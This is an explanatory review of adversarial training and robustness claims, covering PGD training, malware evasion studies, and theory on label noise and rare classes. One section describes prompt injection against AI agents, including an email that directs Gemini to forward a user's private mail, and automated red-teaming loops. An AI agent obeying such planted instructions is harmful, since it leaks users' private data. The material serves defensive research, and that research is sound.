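# Adversarial Training in Deployed Systems and How to Evaluate Robustness Claims

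## What adversarial training is and what a robustness claim says

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer attacks the model, collects the inputs that fool it, trains the model on those inputs paired with the correct answers, and then attacks it again. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers now also apply it to malware filters and to AI agents, which are language models that read a user's email or web pages and act through software tools. A model trained this way usually comes with a robustness claim, which is a statement that all or most attacks on it will fail. Such a claim is hard to check because a test covers only the attacks the tester thought of, and a real attacker can try others.

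The weakness is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, traces it from work on spam filters in 2004 to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to attack both linear models and neural networks. The taxonomy lists adversarial training as one of only three families of defence that have held up for classifiers. Many others failed against stronger attacks.

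### An image and a malicious file

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet recognised as a panda and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The image now often appears in reviews, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

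Malware attacks have a different constraint. The attacker only has to keep the program working, and the changes can be noticeable because nobody looks at the file. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, trained detectors for three families of malicious Windows programs. On unaltered files the detectors were right 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers then ran an automated attack tool that rewrites parts of a malicious file without changing what the program does. Between 77% and 96% of the malicious files got past the detectors, after an average of 16 to 31 queries each.

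### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a defence's robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a claim of robustness to any change in an image is trivially false, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what the photograph showed.

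The attacker's goal depends on the application. For an image classifier, any wrong answer may count as a success, whereas a malware filter's operator worries mostly about malicious files that pass as harmless. The attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box (knows everything about the model and its defences), black-box (can do little more than send inputs and see outputs) or gray-box (somewhere in between). Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography, because designs leak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort to these considerations.

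The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on how much an input may change. In image work, it usually means that no pixel's value may change by more than ε. For malware, the limit is a rule about the program's behaviour, so a "small" change has no obvious meaning, and researchers list the permitted modifications instead.

*REPLICANT*, an Android malware study by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), shows how much the threat model matters. Its attack program practises on a stand-in detector, then gets 20 queries per file to the target detector and sees only the verdict. The same attack method was used throughout. When the stand-in had the same design as the target and training data from the same period, 96.6% of the files evaded detection. The average over all 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target was 78.8%. The figure rose to 94.1% when the researchers counted a file as malware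 only if four antivirus engines flagged it, instead of two. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, advises against directly comparing success rates across different threat models or attacker goals.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

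Here x is an input, y its correct label, and f_θ the model with weights θ. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the model is held fixed. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

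This formulation covers every attack in S, including attacks that nobody has invented. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no allowed change to that input makes the model err, though changes outside S still might. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for most deep networks. Any particular attack may miss the worst change, so a measured robustness score is an upper limit on the true one.

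### One training step

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker runs it. Mądry and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. One step of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and shift each pixel by a random amount within the budget.
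2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening makes the model's answer worse. Move every pixel by 2 in that direction.
3. Project: pull any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the photograph has made seven moves.
5. Give the model the altered photographs with their original, correct labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

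The second and third operations together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

with α = 2 and Π for the projection. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the random shift puts it at 105. Two upward moves take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

The fifth operation needs a justification because the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem allows that dependence to be ignored if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues used the operation anyway and saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily, which is fairly good empirical support for it.

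Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because each of the seven moves requires an extra pass through the network. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Training Evaluation*, a guide for people who assess AI systems, it typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 2 to 10 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 results fit that range. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. As the attacks got stronger, the same network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under a one-step attack to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. These figures are from 2017, and later methods have done considerably better. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks them using a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

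Because the weights change at every step, attacks made against earlier weights become less effective, so the training has to keep producing new ones. Jurečková and colleagues found that after a single round of retraining on successful attacks, renewed attacks still got 6%, 45% and 90% of malicious files past the detectors for the three families. After several rounds, each with fresh attacks on the latest detector, the rates were 0%, 1.89% and 0%.

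Those last percentages appear to come from test sets of only about 50 malicious files per family, and zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Another problem is that the same attack tool supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. When McFadden and colleagues examined this problem, their adversarial training brought evasion below 17% for two attack methods, but the protection weakened as the attacker gained kinds of modification that the defender had not trained on.

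### The linear case

For one kind of model the inner maximum needs no search. Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x + b and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an input with correct label y is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker who may move each coordinate by at most ε does the most harm by moving all of them the full distance, each in the direction that lowers the margin. Coordinate i then costs ε|w_i|, and the margin that survives is

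$$m - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 1, 1) and y = +1. The margin is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the absolute weights add up to 3.5. With ε = 0.2, the attacker removes 0.7 from the margin, which leaves 0.8, and the answer stays correct. With ε = 0.5, the attacker removes 1.75, and the margin falls to −0.25. The attacked input is then (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), and its weighted sum is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which confirms the result. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and no attack with a smaller budget, known or unknown, can change the answer. This kind of guarantee is much harder to obtain for a large network.

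The sum also explains how invisible changes can have such a large effect. A small photograph has about 150,000 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the worst change lowers the margin by 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the margin by about 0.03, so resistance to random noise is very weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of attacked images, and two versions trained on random noise misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%.

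They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic, which is exact for linear classifiers, is only an intuition for deep networks.

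### From pixels to instructions

For a language model, the attacker's δ is a passage of text. Text has no natural ε, so the attacker is limited by the number of attempts instead. An agent also alternates between writing text and calling tools, which interrupts the gradients that PGD needs. Developers therefore replace the inner maximization with a search for attacks that work.

Two kinds of attack matter here. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce what its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that an agent reads on a user's behalf. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who regularly asks Google's Gemini to summarise unread email. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email that tells Gemini to forward the user's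 private mail. In their threat model, the attacker controls only the retrieved text and does not know the private data in advance.

The general training loop, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set it out, begins with red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures. A program writes injections, tries them on the agent in simulated tasks, and keeps each one that made the agent do the attacker's bidding. The developer then trains the agent on the collection, by one of several methods:

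- **Supervised examples.** The developer records what the agent does on clean data and trains it to take the same actions when the injection is present.
- **Preference pairs.** The developer supplies two responses to the same contaminated input, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The agent acts on its own and earns a reward u(1 − a), where u is 1 if it finished the user's task and a is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Only finishing the one and ignoring the other earns anything.

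After that the red-teaming can start again on the new model. Google and OpenAI both run loops of this kind on their own agents.

Adversarial training works poorly when the search for attacks is weak, and a search can be weak even if its attacks often succeed. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated red-teamers on the same small model. One broke 69% of the training tasks and the other 33%. Yet after reinforcement learning on the more successful red-teamer's attacks, the agent still failed in 47.5% of test cases under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the other's. The comparison used only 40 test cases, but the same ordering appeared in three of four settings. The researchers think the more successful red-teamer had probably reworded a few tricks many times, so its attacks kept coming from the same small part of S in the formula.

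The reward includes the user's task because stopping at every attack would fail users who have asked for nothing wrong. A model facing a jailbreak can refuse, since the request itself is what the developer wants to prevent. But the person with the unread email has made a legitimate request, and the hostile message arrives among messages that the agent must read to do its job. If the agent stops, the private mail is safe but the summary never arrives, so any stranger could disable the assistant by sending it an email. In tests by He and colleagues, a filter that discards any suspicious tool output held one attack to a 0.24% success rate, but the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks. The adversarially trained agent let 1.43% of attacks through and completed 58% of tasks.

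### Counting failures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when each is attacked within the budget. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two don't always add up to 100%, because many studies calculate ASR only over inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. McFadden and colleagues, for instance, attacked only malware that every detector had already caught. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy was 45.8%, so the network was wrong on 54.2% of attacked photographs, but it had been wrong on 12.7% before the attack. Calculated only over the photographs the network originally got right, the ASR was about 48%.

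An ASR means little without the number of attempts allowed per case. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 248 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and attacks on some cases may never succeed, but a system with a very low single-attempt ASR can still be broken in an afternoon.

Benign utility is how well the system does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking it. The baseline for judging it is a comparable model without adversarial training. Adversarial training can reduce benign utility severely. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, supervised training cut the share of clean tasks that a small agent completed from 40% to 15%. But this does not always happen. In the same study, a more careful training method left that share slightly above the baseline, and Jurečková and colleagues' detectors became more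 accurate on clean files.

A robustness claim also depends on the kind of attack used in the test. A static attack is prepared in advance and not adjusted to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence. In practice, as He and colleagues point out, "adaptive" can mean that the attacker studies how the defence works, or that the attacker keeps trying and learns from each response. A held-out attack is of a kind the developer withheld from training, and it tests whether the model learned anything beyond the attacks it saw. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can iterate.

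### The form of a complete claim

"Our model is robust to prompt injection" leaves out nearly everything a buyer would need. A complete claim names the system, the attacker's access and budget, the failure rate, the number of attempts behind that rate, and the cost in ordinary use. The PIPETTE results can fill in such a form:

After PIPETTE training, GPT-OSS-20B carried out an attacker's task in 10% of 40 cases, down from 92.5% before the training. The attacker could plant text in the data the model retrieved, watch its responses, and try up to 248 injections per case. With no attack, the model completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 50.5% before the training.

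A claim stated in this much detail can be challenged. Four failures in 40 cases are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 24%. A small language model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks without instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger or better-informed attacker might succeed more often. The claim also covers only the model. A product may add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model such as a filter, a permission limit or a request for confirmation, and these change the failure rate that users experience.

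Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of a robustness claim. Theory and controlled experiments help predict how the failure rate changes when some training labels are wrong (label noise) or when one category has far fewer training examples than the others (a rare class), though in settings much simpler than a product. Benchmarks fix the attacker's access and budget so that models can be compared. Retests with attacks tailored to the defense (adaptive attacks) check whether the reported failure rate holds up. Developers' reports cover deployed systems that outsiders can seldom examine, but the developer chooses what to publish. Case studies, surveys of practitioners and observations of real attacks can supply the base rate, the share of real traffic that is an attack, which is needed to convert a failure rate into an expected number of incidents.

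## What theory predicts when labels are noisy and some classes are rare

The min-max formula averages each training example's worst loss within ε and treats its label as correct. A class with few examples contributes little to that average, so a model can do badly on the class and still have a low average loss. When a label is wrong, adversarial training pushes the model to predict the wrong label for every input within ε of the example. Theorists have worked out the consequences in settings simple enough to solve exactly.

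### A rare class in one dimension

Suppose a detector gives each item a single score x and flags everything above a threshold t. Harmful items are rare and make up a share π of the data. Scores in both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, around +μ for harmful items and −μ for harmless ones. An attacker can move any score by up to ε, where ε is less than μ.

The attacker does the most damage by lowering every harmful item's score by ε and raising every harmless item's score by ε. This is the same as moving the two averages to +(μ−ε) and −(μ−ε). If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the robust errors (the shares of each class that the detector gets wrong under attack) are

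$$\text{rare: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{common: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{t+(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Raising t slightly loses some harmful items and saves some harmless ones. At the best threshold the two effects balance, which happens where the curves, weighted by class share, have equal height:

$$\pi\, e^{-(t-(\mu-\varepsilon))^2/2\sigma^2} = (1-\pi)\, e^{-(t+(\mu-\varepsilon))^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

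After taking logarithms the squared terms cancel, which leaves

$$t^* = \frac{\sigma^2 \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}{2(\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived this result for any number of dimensions and proved that no other classifier, however complex, has a lower robust error on such data. When the classes are balanced, the logarithm is zero, so the threshold stays at 0 with or without an attacker. If one class is rare, the threshold sits on the rare class's side, and a larger ε shrinks the denominator, which moves the threshold further toward that class.

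Let μ = 1, σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and π = 1/6, so that the logarithm is ln 5, or 1.609. Without an attacker the best threshold is 0.25 × 1.609 / 2 = 0.20. With one it is 0.25 × 1.609 / 1 = 0.40. The error rates are:

| Threshold and condition | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.20), no attack | 5.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary (0.20), under attack | 28% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
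| Robust (0.40), no attack | 11.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Robust (0.40), under attack | 42% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Balanced classes (0), under attack | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Ideal adversarial training would find the robust threshold, which lowers the overall error under attack from 11.3% to 10.0% but raises the share of harmful items that get through from 28% to 42%. An operator who saw only the overall error would conclude that the detector had improved and that the imbalanced problem was easier than the balanced one. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) prove in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* that adversarial training in this model leaves the rare class less robust than ordinary training does, whatever the degree of imbalance.

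The problem gets worse as the harmful class gets rarer. If one item in a hundred is harmful and nothing else changes, the robust threshold is 1.15. The detector then misses 90% of attacked harmful items and 62% of unaltered ones. Its robust accuracy is 99.0%, about the same as a detector that never flags anything.

This calculation assumes the attacker can tamper with both classes, which is often the wrong threat model. Malware authors, for example, usually alter only malicious files. If the attacker alters only the rare class, its average falls to 0.5 while the common class stays at −1, and the best threshold drops from 0.20 to 0.02. The detector then misses 17% of attacked harmful items instead of 28%, and false alarms rise from 0.8% to 2.1%. So adversarial training can help or hurt the rare class, depending on which classes the developer attacks during training.

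Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this as a remedy in *Taming the Long Tail*. They train with a larger perturbation budget for rare classes than for common ones, and their analysis of a similar two-class model suggests that well-chosen budgets can even out the error rates. In the example above, a training budget of 0.5 for the rare class and 0 for the common one produces the threshold of 0.02. If the attacker then attacks both classes, the error is 17% for the rare class and 15% for the common one. But the overall error rises from 10% to 15%, so a developer competing on the overall score has a reason not to do this.

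Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes centred at −μ, 0 and +μ, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. In this setting, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error than the classifier that is best without an attacker. They also found that a small change in the problem, such as a slightly different ε, can abruptly change which robust classifier is best.

### How a wrong label becomes a weakness

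Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. If a training photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog", a network that has fitted the label classifies that photograph as a dog, and perhaps also a small region of similar images around it. A new photograph of a cat almost never falls in that region by chance, but an attacker can alter one so that it does.

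Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, made this into a theorem with four assumptions:

- K balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data, and each contains at least c₂/K of it.
- All inputs in a ball have the same true class.
- Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else.
- The classifier fits every one of its m training labels.

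If

$$m \ge \frac{K}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{K}{\beta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − β the classifier's robust error against a budget of 2ρ is at least c₁.

The proof is a counting argument. Each training example has probability at least ηc₂/K of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The probability that none of the m examples does so is at most e^(−mηc₂/K), which the condition on m keeps below β/K. Every ball therefore probably contains a mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier is wrong by assumption.

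For instance, suppose all the data is divided equally among 100 balls, 1% of labels are wrong, and β is 5%. Then 10,000 × ln 2,000, or about 76,000, training examples are enough for the attacker to succeed on every input. The classifier may still have perfect accuracy on unaltered data, because it only has to be wrong at the mislabelled points.

The first two assumptions are hard to justify for real images. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a bound without them. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the whole region where data occur. If m is at least (8N/η) ln(2N/β), then with probability at least 1 − β any classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least 1/4 against a perturbation budget of ρ. The main step of the proof shows that balls containing a reasonable amount of data cover much of the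 distribution. Each of those balls then contains a mislabelled example, as before.

The N that the theorem requires can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem needs 10^784 examples, while the experiment they wanted to explain had 50,000. A better proof wouldn't remove this exponential requirement without further assumptions. To show this, they constructed data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy examples and stay robust because the examples are so far apart that an attacker can seldom reach a mislabelled one.

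Real networks become much more vulnerable with ordinary amounts of noisy data. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that a network misclassifies a far larger region around a mislabeled training point than it has to. They prove this can happen in a two-dimensional example, but it is a conjecture for neural networks.

It is also unrealistic to assume that labelling errors are independent, because people mislabel odd-looking images more often than typical ones. An attacker who starts from a typical image may find no mislabelled example close enough to exploit. Paleka and Sanyal prove, for an artificial dataset with many small subgroups, that errors confined to those subgroups can be nearly harmless at a noise rate where evenly spread errors are not. Their experiment with human labelling mistakes on CIFAR-10 was consistent with this. Evenly spread errors, however, do damage comparable to the worst possible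 choice of labels if the attacker has twice the budget and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

The assumption of a perfect fit matters most here, because adversarially trained networks often leave some wrong labels unfitted. This protects them from label noise but makes them less accurate on rare cases. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a mislabelled cat and a correctly labelled but unusual dog pose the same problem in training, since each is an isolated example whose neighbours mostly have another label. Adversarial training tends to leave both unfitted, so the network is likely to misclassify similar unusual dogs in the test data.

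Extra training data can increase a model's error under attack if the model fits every noisy measurement exactly. Peng and Yang (2026) studied this problem for models that predict a number, in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They found that a model that fits every measurement exactly can learn as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, when there is no attacker, but not when there is one. The attacker chooses the worst of the noisy training points within reach, and a larger training set puts more of them within reach. This disadvantage under attack fades if the model may miss each measurement by a large enough margin.

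*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a similar explosion of error even when the true function is robust. However, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a small, two-layer image model can fit its adversarial training data completely and still have a low robust test error. The proof requires a suitable relationship between the signal-to-noise ratio and the size of the attack.

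### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the one-dimensional example, the robust threshold raised the error on unaltered data from 1.6% to 2.1%. Some loss was unavoidable because the best threshold with an attacker differs from the best threshold without one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a much sharper conflict with balanced classes.

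The data have one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. There are also d weak features, each with a spread of 1 and an average shifted towards the correct label by about 3/√d. With d = 10,000 the shift is 0.03, so a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the mean of all 10,000 has a spread of only 0.01 and points to the correct label 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will use it. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 changes the shift from +0.03 to −0.03, and the mean is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

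On such data, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. To see why, take a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of natural inputs the strong feature contradicts the label. The classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, since it errs on only 1% of all inputs, so in at least four fifths of such conflicts it sides with the weak features. The attacker now takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result is statistically identical to a natural conflict from the other class. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least four times in five, and this time it is wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 95% × 20% = 19%. (If the classifier makes its 1% of errors elsewhere, the ceiling is lower still.)

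A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces this solution, whereas ordinary training produces one with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not change either result.

The argument assumes that nothing in the data is both hard to manipulate and more than 95% reliable. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and the dispute is mainly about whether it holds. It looks doubtful for photographs, because people recognise them accurately and aren't fooled by small pixel changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked it by measuring distances between images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale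 from 0 to 1, while an attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.031. Three other datasets gave similar results after a handful of duplicate or very noisy images were removed.

If classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy under any attack with a budget below r, because an attacked input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. But this requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss on these datasets comes from current training methods. That conclusion seems right for curated photographs, though they warn that such benchmarks can give a false sense of security about harder tasks.

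A robust classifier may also exist but be practically impossible to learn. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed data with many large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary hidden rule determines the label from the large features, and the tiny feature repeats the label. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature gets 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust learner must therefore find the hidden rule, and because the rule is arbitrary, it can only memorise the combinations in the training data. With 16 large features, 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of the 65,536 combinations, and the learner has to guess the rest. Its robust accuracy averages less than 51% over the possible rules. More data helps, unlike in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, but the amount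 needed grows exponentially with the number of large features.

The unavoidable part of the accuracy loss may be small. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) calculates it for two balanced, normally distributed classes with many features. For small perturbation budgets ε, it grows at most as ε², so halving the budget cuts this bound to a quarter. If real data behaved like this, most of the accuracy loss developers measure would come from imperfect training.

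Theorists are still working on the question. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, a simplified transformer loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) estimates how far adversarial training moves a decision boundary, including with finite data. It also describes Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple for the robust task.

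### Using the proofs in practice

These theorems are useful for deciding what to measure, but none of them gives a failure rate for a product. An operator can't look up μ and σ for a neural network, and nobody knows the hidden structure of real traffic well enough to check the other assumptions. The imbalance result is a reason to ask for the robust error on each class and the number of test cases behind it. A test set of 1,000 items with 1% harmful content has only ten harmful items, and a detector that catches all ten under attack could still have a true miss rate of 26%.

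The label-noise results are a reason to ask how the developer found and corrected wrong labels, and whether the final model fits the wrong labels that remain. A model can be vulnerable even when it doesn't meet the conditions of these results. For example, a digit classifier trained on 50,000 images is far outside the range of Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, but it can still be very vulnerable.

Whether robustness and accuracy conflict depends on the data, so a vendor can report strong robustness with no loss of accuracy without contradicting any theorem. But the proof by Yang and colleagues doesn't support the vendor's claim, because a robust classifier may exist without being the one in the product. None of these proofs carries over directly to language-model agents, because text has no natural ε.

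## Controlled experiments with imperfect training data

A controlled experiment changes one feature of the training data, keeps the rest of the training as constant as possible, and measures the finished model. This lets researchers test theoretical predictions on real networks, mostly small ones. They have studied wrong labels, rare classes and, most recently, collections of attacks that repeat the same few tricks.

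### Wrong labels and robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks can usually keep training until they fit every training photograph without getting worse on new ones. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test photographs peaks partway through, typically soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It then falls while accuracy on attacked training photographs keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak gave about as much robustness as almost any refinement of adversarial training published up to then.

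Robust accuracy can fall several percentage points from its peak by the end of training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare. A small network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from a peak of 31.8% to 27.0% at the end of training. A larger network's fell from 32.8% to 26.5%, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73% to 66%. A robustness score therefore depends on which saved copy of the network the developer tested, and choosing the copy that scores best on the test set slightly inflates the score.

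Wrong labels are one suspected cause of robust overfitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022) argues that adversarial training creates label noise even in perfectly labelled data, because it gives each attacked input the label of the original. In the earlier one-dimensional detector, the class averages are +1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones, with a spread of 0.5. If the classes are equally common, about 92% of unaltered items that score +0.3 are harmful. But when an attack moves a harmless item from −0.2 to +0.3, adversarial training still labels it harmless. A network that trains for long enough memorises such labels. A larger perturbation budget creates more of them, which would explain why robust overfitting depends on the budget. Dong, Liu and Shang propose replacing the inherited label with estimated probabilities.

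The argument is easier to accept for the detector than for photographs. A photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to any person after each pixel has changed by 0.007, so its label isn't wrong in the everyday sense. At most, the label is more certain than the altered pixels justify.

In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied label noise that was present from the start. They found that wrong labels harmed adversarial training less than ordinary training. They also found that wrong labels can be spotted by counting the PGD steps needed to move the network's prediction away from the given label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", one step is often enough, whereas a photograph of a typical dog takes several. A developer can therefore check the photographs that need the fewest steps. An unusual but correctly labelled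 dog may also need few steps, so deleting these photographs unchecked will probably remove rare cases too.

These experiments used image classifiers from 2020 to 2022. They show how label noise causes harm, but they don't establish what noise rate is tolerable in a malware filter. Experiments that flip labels at random may also overstate the harm, because human labelling mistakes are less evenly spread.

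### Making a class rare on purpose

To study rare classes, researchers delete photographs from a balanced dataset. If the full set has N photographs in each of C classes and K is the chosen imbalance ratio, class number i keeps

$$N_i = N \cdot K^{-(i-1)/(C-1)}$$

photographs, chosen at random. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class. With K = 50, the aeroplanes keep all 5,000, the next class keeps about 3,240, and so on down to 100 trucks. About 14,000 photographs remain of the original 50,000. The test set stays balanced.

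This procedure changes two things, because the new dataset is smaller as well as uneven. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects by adding a second dataset of the same size, with its photographs spread evenly across the classes. After training on the small, even dataset, the network did somewhat worse on every class than after training on all 50,000 photographs. After training on the uneven dataset, it was more robust on the common classes than after training on the full dataset, but much less robust on the rare ones. The network had learned to favour common classes in its answers, which made photographs from those classes harder to attack and photographs from rare classes easier.

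Cho and colleagues tested their theorem about rare classes in the same way. With a small budget of 2 on the pixel scale, adversarial training improved overall robust accuracy, as expected, but the network with ordinary training resisted attack better on the rarest class.

### Four ways to rebalance the training

Wu and colleagues proposed the first remedy, RoBal. It changes adversarial training in four ways:

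1. **Ignore lengths.** A network normally scores a class by multiplying two lists of numbers, one describing the photograph and one describing the class. The result depends on the angle between the two lists and on their lengths. The lists for rare classes tend to be shorter, which lowers their scores, and successful attacks tend to lengthen the list for the photograph. RoBal therefore uses only the angle.
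2. **Give common classes a head start.** During training, RoBal adds the logarithm of the class size to each class's score. Aeroplanes get 3.9 more than trucks, since ln(5,000/100) = 3.9. The network has to score a training truck at least 3.9 higher as a truck than as an aeroplane to get it right. At test time the head start disappears, and the habit of scoring trucks generously remains.
3. **Restore a margin for common classes.** Because of the head start, the network can get a training aeroplane right with little effort. RoBal makes up for this by requiring a larger safety margin for larger classes.
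4. **Penalise inconsistency.** An extra term in the loss grows when the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a photograph differ.

At an imbalance ratio of 50, RoBal raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 62.3% to 74.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.2% to 32.0%. Robust accuracy rose from 26.0% to 29.0% at a ratio of 100, and from 35.5% to 38.9% at a ratio of 10.

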